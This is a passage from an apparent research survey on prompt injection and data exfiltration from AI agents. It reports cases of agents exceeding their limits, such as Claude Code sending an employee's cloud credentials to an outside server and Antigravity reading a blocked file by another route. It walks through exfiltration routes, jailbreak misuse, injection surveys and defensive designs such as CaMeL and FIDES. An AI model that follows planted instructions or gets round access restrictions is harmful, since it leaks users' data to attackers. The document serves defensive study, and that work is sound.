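Google also had a separate model for detecting malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack because the payload looked like an ordinary request to summarise meetings and create an event. The danger came from who had written the request and who could read the result, and neither was apparent from the wording. Restricting URLs would not have helped, because the data never left Google Calendar. Google confirmed the flaw and added protections.

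### Uploads to an attacker's account

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox with limited network access. The sandbox could contact Anthropic's API, which includes the Files API for storing files. Uploaded files go to the account whose API key is sent with the request. An attacker could therefore include their own key in the payload, have Claude upload the victim's data, and download it from their own account.

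Rehberger described this upload route in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. SecurityWeek reports that the attack could extract a user's past conversations through Claude's memory feature. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. After he published the attack, the company told him that such flaws were in scope for its reporting programme. The second decision was better, because Anthropic could fix the upload route without making the model harder to persuade.

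In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that data could be leaked by the same route from a different product, Claude Cowork. This desktop agent for office work can read a folder the user chooses, which in the demonstration contained confidential property files. PromptArmor objected to Anthropic's advice that users watch for suspicious actions, arguing that non-programmers can't be expected to recognise them.

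In March 2026, Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, described a version that worked in an ordinary Claude.ai chat with no outside accounts or extra tools connected. Luz works at Oasis Security, which combined three flaws:

- **Hidden text in a link.** A link could open a new chat with a question already entered. Part of the text could be invisible to the user, but Claude received all of it when the user pressed Enter.
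- **Uploads through the Files API.** The hidden text told Claude to search the user's conversation history and upload what it found to the attacker's account.
- **A redirect on Anthropic's website.** An address on claude.com would forward visitors to any site. An attacker could place a Google advertisement that showed the genuine domain but led to the prepared chat.

The stolen conversations could include business plans or health concerns. An attacker could also use the advertising system to target a particular industry, or even particular email addresses.

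Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Luz published the attack. An update to the post on 27 May still described the other issues as "currently being addressed". Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* later reported that Anthropic had dealt with the advertising route. It also described a new entry point in Claude's desktop app, which sent the prompt in a link without waiting for the user to press Enter. The researchers again used the Files API to extract the data. Anthropic restored the requirement that the user send the prompt.

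In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As in the link attacks on Copilot, the payload arrived as the user's own message. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and readable files would reliably stop this kind of attack.

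### What a permitted domain allows

In its account of the Cowork flaw, Anthropic writes that it had treated its list of permitted domains as a filter on destinations. The filter worked as designed, since every upload went to an address on the list. But permission to contact a domain also lets an agent use every function on it, including uploading files to other people's accounts.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API before they leave the sandbox. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own access token, so it rejects those that use the attacker's key. Anthropic put it inside the sandbox because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The proxy should stop the upload however persuasive the payload is, but it protects only the API's domain.

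Other companies have made the same mistake with different services. Willison describes three cases:

| Product | Data within reach | What the permitted domain allowed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email assistant | Dozens of emails, including financial and medical ones | Google Forms recorded data that arrived in an image address, so the attacker could use their own form | Superhuman issued a fix |
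| Salesforce Agentforce, an assistant for sales staff | Details of potential customers | The domain had expired, and the researchers registered it themselves | Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the agent's outbound links |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | Source code and cloud credentials | A public service let anyone record incoming requests | Google listed data leaks as a known issue it was working on |

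Antigravity also had a rule against opening certain private files, but the rule covered only some of its tools. When those tools blocked access to a file, the model read it with a general command. A restriction on data therefore has to apply to every tool that can reach it, just as a restriction on domains has to account for every service they offer.

### Link previews in messaging apps

Many people use agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, the app may fetch the page to show its title and a thumbnail. This request sends the full URL to the server, just as a click would.

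PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, from February 2026, describes how an attacker can use link previews to steal private data. A payload makes the agent reply with a link that contains the data. If the app previews links, the data leaks as soon as the agent sends the message, rather than only when the user clicks, which makes the attack zero-click. The attacker can obtain anything the agent knows about the user, and a log from PromptArmor's test included a name and a secret key.

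OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, was exposed by default to data leaks through link previews when people used it through Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists risks in Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio. An agent's developer who doesn't know what the messaging app does may wrongly assume that a link stays inactive until someone clicks it.

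OpenClaw users can stop the leak by turning off previews for Telegram, but only if they know about the setting. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers control previews for each chat, and wants agent developers to use that control. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explained the risk in 2024 and gave a remedy for Slack apps, but OpenClaw still shipped with the unsafe default two years later.

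### Agents that give work to other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its AI agents can find one another and pass on tasks. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could exploit this to reach an agent with more powerful tools than the one that read the attacker's instructions.

The attacker wrote instructions into a record, such as a support ticket. When an employee with greater access asked a simple agent to process the ticket, that agent called a second agent that could read and change other records. By default, the agents worked with the permissions of the employee who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. An agent could therefore copy data the employee could see to a place where the attacker could read it.

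A developer who checked only the first agent would have found little to worry about, because it had no dangerous tools of its own. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as designed, and updated its documentation. AppOmni agreed that the behavior was not a bug in the model and blamed the default settings. It recommended separating agents into teams by task and having a person supervise the powerful agents.

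The company's reply is accurate but not very reassuring. Delegation lets an agent get help with tasks it can't do alone, but it also lets a payload reach tools that the first agent to read it doesn't have. Customers also have to know about the risk before they can decide to change the default settings.

### Encoded instructions

A model can often read coded instructions that a filter misses. Willison describes one example, an attack by Zenity Labs on Cursor, a coding assistant. Some companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. The attacker sent an email containing encoded instructions that looked like part of an error report. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, it decoded the instructions and, at least some of the time, followed them, finding a login token in the developer's code and including it in a request to the attacker's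 server. Models often refuse to steal credentials, so the attacker described the token by its appearance and gave it a harmless name.

Cursor called this a known issue. It advised users to review each outside tool before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. This advice is hard to follow when the tool is a ticketing system, which exists partly to collect messages from strangers.

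A disclosure about xAI's Grok in August 2026 involved encrypted instructions that the model decoded itself. Encryption poses the same problem for a filter as encoding does. A developer could add a decoder for common formats, but Glukhov and colleagues' argument about output filters also applies here. A second check is most useful after decoding, when the model tries to act.

### The range of exit routes

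Image loading, one of the routes below, caused several of the Copilot leaks. The middle column lists the system that passes the data on after the model writes its output.

| Exit route | System that passes the data on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A web page the agent opens | The vendor's browsing tool | ShadowLeak |
| A choice among fixed addresses | The vendor's browsing tool | ZombieAgent |
| An entry in a shared record | The calendar or ticketing service | Gemini calendar |
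| An upload to the attacker's account | A permitted storage service | Claudy Day |
| An image in an answer | The user's browser | Superhuman |
| A link in a message | The messaging app's preview feature | OpenClaw on Telegram |
| A request to another agent | The second agent's tools | ServiceNow |

Any output that another system fetches, stores or displays can carry data. OpenAI says such an attack needs a source, through which the attacker influences the model, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Developers can list an agent's tools fairly easily, but these cases show that they also have to list what other software does with the agent's output. Even an email that an agent sends to its own user can leak data if the mail program loads images, as PromptArmor found with Copilot Cowork.

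Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products. Radware, for example, invites readers of both its reports to try its protection for agents. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and vendors confirmed and fixed many of the flaws. But a security company has little reason to publish an attack that failed, and researchers tend to choose well-known products because the results attract more attention. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind that it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to send the data, but it has an interest in saying so and gives no figures. The cases are therefore good evidence of how data can leave an assistant, but not of which assistant is safest.

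## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude described so far, and usually told the vendor before publishing. Attacks by other people are harder to find. The public web is the easiest place to look, because anyone can plant a payload there and it can be found by searching a copy of the web.

### Planted instructions on the public web

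In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages containing familiar injection phrases. Because most such pages are articles about prompt injection, the Gemini model then classified each phrase as fitting the page or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the remaining cases were pranks or attempts at self-promotion. One site included instructions for AI assistants to change their tone, and some businesses told them to recommend the business over its competitors. Other site owners tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few sites included instructions for agents to delete the files on the user's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google found only a small number of attempts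 to steal data, all fairly crude, and little sign that anyone had adopted the exfiltration methods researchers published in 2025.

Google's only measure of scale is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't say how many it found, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and one site that repeats a payload on all its pages could account for much of it. Google also reports no successful hijack.

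Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Two services that scan the internet for servers supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

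In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, often in technical headers that browsers never display. Across the full set, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13, fewer than one in a thousand, were requests for data, nine for the system prompt and four for other secrets.

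The search terms partly determined this result. Khodayari and colleagues looked for phrases used to make a model drop its instructions, so it is not surprising that 99% of what they found was meant to replace the model's task. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like office correspondence addressed to a person. The counts are therefore a lower bound, and they represent crude payloads better than careful ones.

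Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different payloads by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 attempts, or about 1.6%. Small open models did so most often, in 8.0% of attempts when they received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. The rate for commercial models was 0.6% across all formats. In six attempts, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done.

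In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more threatening mix of injections. In its monitoring data, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, 9.5% to get harmful content past an AI moderator, 8.1% to promote malicious sites in search results and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised payments. Unit 42 rates the last four categories, which total 38%, as high or critical in severity.

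Unit 42's 38% is better read as the share of payloads that would be serious if they worked, because Unit 42 rates severity by what the payload's author wanted rather than by the likely outcome. A line on a website telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical, although it could do damage only if a visiting agent had a database it could delete and followed the instruction. A request for sensitive information in the copyright notice of a personal website has the same rating. Unit 42 also doesn't give the size of its sample.

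### Scams written for machines

Some of the pages clearly belong to criminals. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. It contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the product, hidden in different ways and in several languages. The page's author had labelled some of the methods in the code. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in real use.

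Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious sites that imitate legitimate services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report of the same name, one site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and another imitated a cryptocurrency service. The operators of both had pushed their sites up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. This suggests they expected to profit, but it doesn't show that any agent paid.

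Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers another set of payloads, collected by the security company Forcepoint. The attackers wanted to get money, delete data or obtain access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani says that the harm depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low risk.

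Attackers have also typed payloads directly into exposed systems. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes prompts sent to servers running popular software for building agents, such as LangChain and Flowise. The attackers wanted the prompts to make an agent run a command on its computer. They couldn't see the agent's output, so they looked for confirmation through another channel. Looking for confirmation is better evidence of serious intent than a hidden line on a web page, since a prankster has little reason to check whether a payload worked.

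Payloads can also backfire. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes a script padded with thousands of lines of notices in many languages, meant to deceive an AI code reviewer. In Cloudflare's tests on short pieces of code, false safety claims of this kind made most of the less advanced models more suspicious. The company then studied longer files.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions for visiting agents

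A company the user does business with can also plant the instructions. At the start of December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned text addressed to the AI agent using it (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). After about an hour of normal use, several kinds of query began to fail, and some returned a long block of English text instead of an answer.

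The text contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the email address attached to the developer's code, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. The requested data also included the agent's name and model, its current task, its operating instructions and the tools it could use. The developer's queries required none of this information, which would be useful to an attacker for reconnaissance.

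The developer then checked whether someone had tampered with the tool or the connection. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a different program received the same text when it identified itself exactly as Alibaba's tool did, but received ordinary responses when the developer changed the version number in that identification. The connection also had a valid Alibaba certificate.

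Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own. It said that frequent calls by an agent had triggered its defences against abuse, which blocked the requests and returned questions about the environment they came from. The company said it would use the answers only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them as prompts. The Hacker News notes that the company's explanation doesn't account for why a single request could produce the text, although earlier heavy use may have flagged the developer's setup.

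No one has confirmed any loss of data. The developer sent nothing, The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had complied, and the company hasn't said whether it received anything.

Alibaba's stated purpose is plausible, since many websites in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues also used injections to identify bots. But asking for a customer's login name goes further than asking a bot to reveal itself. The company could have asked the customer, who could have refused. The case also shows a weakness in defences that distrust only unfamiliar sources, because the developer had chosen this tool and had good reason to let an agent read its replies.

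### Coding assistants as accomplices

Malware can directly instruct an AI assistant already installed on a victim's computer. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on the public registry npm. The versions stayed there for a few hours. When a developer installed one, a script collected login tokens, keys and other secrets. If the computer had Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool or Amazon Q, the script started the assistant with its permission checks turned off and told it to search for files likely to contain secrets.

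The script then posted what it had collected in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. The malware was running with the user's permissions, so it could give the assistant orders as if it were the user. Using the assistant let the malware search without a fixed list of file names. Some assistants refused, but the script also gathered secrets by ordinary means, so a refusal didn't prevent the theft.

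GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets in code, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the public repositories. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. These losses are well established, but how much the assistants contributed is much less clear, because a conventional script could have found many of the same files.

In the Cline incident of February 2026, the attacker seems to have gained access through an AI agent. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used the agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a payload in a report's title could make the agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with files that the release process later reused, and so obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

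Khan published the flaw on 9 February, after private reports went unanswered. Cline then removed the agent but failed to cancel one of the exposed publishing tokens. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw. According to Khan, another person had found the test version of the attack and used it against Cline.

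The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The token theft and the unauthorised release are confirmed, but the download count measures exposure rather than harm. Some downloads would have come from automated systems, and OpenClaw is not itself malware. An attacker who had included a script like the one in Nx could have used the same route to do far more damage. The basic mistake was to let an agent that read strangers' text run commands on a system connected to the release process.

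### Jailbreaks in use

Criminals were selling access to jailbroken models by 2024. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a business that ran sexual role-play chatbots on stolen cloud accounts. The operators charged subscribers, while the account owners paid for the computing. The operators got around the models' refusals by using fictional scenarios in which the usual rules supposedly didn't apply.

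The security company Permiso studied LLM hijacking by deliberately leaking one of its own Amazon access keys, which someone found within minutes. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that heavy use began about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Nearly all the conversations were sexual, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. Permiso logged thousands of successful jailbreaks for paying customers. Amazon replied that its services were operating as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is true of the leaked key, but it doesn't explain why the jailbreaks worked.

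In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It said the group broke into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each intrusion.

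Anthropic discovered the activity in September, and over the following ten days it banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its evidence was its own record of the conversations, which it didn't publish. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticised the report for leaving out technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders check for the same intruders. Some experts doubted that attackers could get so much independent work from a model that often frustrated legitimate users.

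Anthropic's own report supports part of that objection. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate of 80–90% also depends on what counts as work, since a model can carry out most of the steps while people make the most important choices. The report of misuse is credible because Anthropic could read the conversations and was admitting that its safeguards had failed, but outsiders cannot check how autonomously the model acted.

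In June 2026, people claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and a text presented as its system prompt began to circulate. The jailbreak claim had some basis, since a bypass led to the model's temporary withdrawal that month, but the same bypass also worked on less capable models.

The supposed system prompt needs separate evidence, because a model can misstate its instructions even after a successful jailbreak. A match with a version published by Anthropic would confirm the text, and comparing extractions, as Zhang and colleagues did, could make it more credible. Even a genuine copy would expose the developer's instructions, not any user's conversations.

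### Leaks without a hijack

The text in a context window also passes through other companies' computers. Developers often send requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one of many companies running models. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a study of what happens to those requests. Between July and November, a team led by HD Moore had sent nearly two million test prompts containing canaries, which are planted data that reveal when someone uses them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, the canaries in each prompt were a unique web address, a fake login and an Amazon key to a real but empty account.

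According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the researchers sent each secret to one provider in one request. If anyone used the secret, the researchers knew which request had leaked. This let them observe leaks as they happened, which a search for planted instructions can't do.

Attackers obtained prompts from at least three companies that host models. In the worst case, they stole about 200 Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They also looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to add their own users to the accounts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that real customers' prompts passed through the same systems and were almost certainly copied too. Unlike the theft of the test keys, this copying is a strong inference and has not been confirmed.

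The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model received them, so Moore concluded that the thieves were copying data at the point where it entered the provider's systems. They did not need to manipulate a model, so even one that resisted every injection would not have prevented the theft.

Other leaks didn't require a break-in. Some resellers could read and keep prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the web addresses planted in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. A visit alone doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt, because software may open a link as soon as it arrives. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one link that someone in China opened 24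 days after the request, so some system must have kept it.

OpenRouter, the router in the study, said that no one had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it lists. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies them and gives their explanations:

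| Provider | How prompts leaked | Period affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts | June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to the model developer MiniMax | 28 May to 11 November |

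The study shows that a developer can close every exfiltration channel in an application and still lose the contents of the context window. Filters that remove passwords and keys before a request leaves would help, but they would miss a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences. The study doesn't show that every provider leaks, and the number of stolen keys isn't a leak rate for the industry, because the thefts were concentrated at a few companies.

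### Why incidents are hard to count

Victims of a successful hijack often see a normal answer, so they have nothing to report. According to Under30CEO, the three breached hosting providers were also unaware of the theft until Dragos told them. Failed attacks are often easier to notice because the payload remains on the page or the model's answer mentions it. Known cases may therefore overrepresent failed attacks.

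Investigators often lack logs of what attackers did. Krebs on Security reports that Amazon's service didn't record prompts and answers by default in 2024, and that none of the victims Permiso examined had turned on full logging. The victims could see that someone had used their accounts, but not what for. Even a complete log can be ambiguous after an indirect injection, because it may show only that an assistant with permission to read a file and open a web page did both. An investigator also needs the text the assistant had read to recognise an attack, and the attacker may since have changed the page it came from.

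The web surveys can't cover the places where researchers' attacks have been most successful, such as private inboxes, shared documents and calendars. They also miss sites that show a payload only to AI agents. But they include jokes, experiments and protests against scraping, which make the number of injections look more alarming than it is. The missing cases are likely to be more dangerous than the extra ones, so these errors don't cancel out.

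Reporting is also uneven. The Alibaba case became public because one developer read a response meant for an agent, and the espionage campaign because Anthropic chose to report it. A company that finds a small leak may fix it and tell only the affected customers, or nobody. No vendor monitors the conversation when someone jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer.

Few confirmed thefts through indirect injection have become public, which could mean that they are rare or that victims seldom notice them. An operator can get better evidence about its own systems by planting canaries where its assistants can read them, as Dragos recommends. But if a canary passes through the assistant and an outside provider, the operator still has to work out which one leaked it.

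## Tests of designs that contain a hijacked model

Training and filtering make a hijack less likely, but determined attackers still succeed some of the time. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect injection isn't a problem a company solves and moves on from. Some designers therefore assume that a payload will eventually hijack the model, and try to limit what the attacker gains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the guiding rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

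### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops an idea that Willison published in 2023, of dividing an assistant between a model that can use tools and a model that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the parts, which work together as follows:

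1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program to carry out the request. It never sees an email, a web page or any other tool result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool result under a variable name.
3. When the task involves understanding some text, the program passes the variable to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its output goes into another variable.
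4. The interpreter records where each value came from, what it depends on and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call's arguments against a security policy.

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John's address. An attacker has sent the user an invitation containing an instruction for the assistant to email the schedule to the attacker as well.

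In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the invitation also chooses the next tool call, so the payload may work. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the invitation. Even if the payload takes over that model completely, it can only write text into a variable. The program still contains a single email call, with John's address already filled in.

The policy check matters when the planner can't know the recipient in advance. If the user wants the schedule sent to whoever organised the afternoon meeting, the address has to come from the calendar, and the attacker's invitation might supply it. The program runs as planned, but the interpreter's records show that the address came from an outsider who has no right to read the rest of the calendar, so a suitable policy would block the call.

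CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model resisting the payload, so a more persuasive payload doesn't weaken it.

### CaMeL's results

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack on tasks from AgentDojo. A language model rewrote each payload over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, with attacks succeeding in at most 1.8% of cases, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. With GPT-4o-mini, task completion fell from 66.7% without a defence to 26.3%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 from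 70.2% to 40.4%.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in a system where one agent delegates work to four others. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL sets its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can try another tool when a search result shows that it needs one, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already included that step. The planner also has to write code to handle results it has never seen, so developers must document every tool's exact output format.

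That problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many fallback steps. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. This shows that the design can work, but few people would accept such a loss in a product.

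Systems with several agents create a different problem, because one agent's output can become another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a database agent, a messaging agent and a coordinator, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator both handled a payload in the database as data, but the coordinator put the summary containing it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the payload as part of its user's request and added an email to the attacker.

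They fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with the two channels. The attacks were set in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the traced example is better evidence for the fix than the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%.

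### What CaMeL leaves open

Control-flow integrity covers which tools the agent calls but not whether the text is true, so a payload can still change the content of an authorised message. In the schedule example, John could receive a false list of meetings, and a user who asks for a summary of their email could receive a misleading one.

An attacker can also make the agent follow a branch that its plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with fake cookie notices. Real websites often show these notices, so plans usually include a step to handle them. When an advertisement imitated one, the quarantined model could mistake it for a real notice, and the agent's planned click then led to the attacker's site. It is harder to write a policy for clicks than for emails, because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen.

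CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. Its records of sources and permitted recipients can express detailed rules, but as *SPA* (2026) points out, the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such policies, so their results support the claim that it protects the plan but don't measure how well it protects the data passing through the plan.

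The interpreter can also fail to track what a value depends on. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the variable stays "no", it reveals that the word is absent, but the interpreter may treat the value as independent of the email. Better software could fix this error. Peters-Gill and colleagues also discuss a leak through CaMeL's retries, because the pattern of blocked and permitted calls can reveal private information. Their own version avoids this leak by not retrying.

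### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for protecting an agent that plans one step at a time. FIDES builds on an older security method that labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go.

One label records whether data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two rules:

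- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted information.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The rule about recipients doesn't stop a hijack, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak. The rule about decisions would block most useful work if the planner read every tool result, because one outside email would make the context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind variable names, much as CaMeL does. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. The planner can also read the value itself, but it then loses access to the tools that require a trusted context.

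One way around this is to limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". If a user wants the agent to add any meeting requested by email to their calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether such a request exists. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attacker's instruction, and a policy can let the planner act on it. The protection weakens if an attacker can observe many such decisions, since 20 are enough to encode a six-digit login code. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent leaks through the order or timing of tool calls.

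The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o and a fixed attack, without the restricted answers. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, according to the researchers' own review of the cases that the benchmark had counted as successes. The checks provided the security, and FIDES recovered some of the work they blocked. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

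| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Average completion across the four sets fell from about 84% with the undefended agent to 50% with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

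A better model can't complete all the tasks that fail under FIDES, because some conflict with its policy. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, for example to change a payment. FIDES blocks these by design, because it can't distinguish the user's genuine file from one an attacker has altered unless someone has labelled the file as trusted.

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also built prototypes with GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Developers can now use the design, but that doesn't show how many do or how well it works against real attackers.

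### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend agents that can do only certain kinds of work, and describe six patterns for building them.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Anything that depends on reading a result |
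| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | Tasks whose next step depends on that text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free text from several documents combined |
| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted values by name without reading them | Plans that depend on understanding those values |
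| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps the planner can't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Answers that depend on the user's exact wording |

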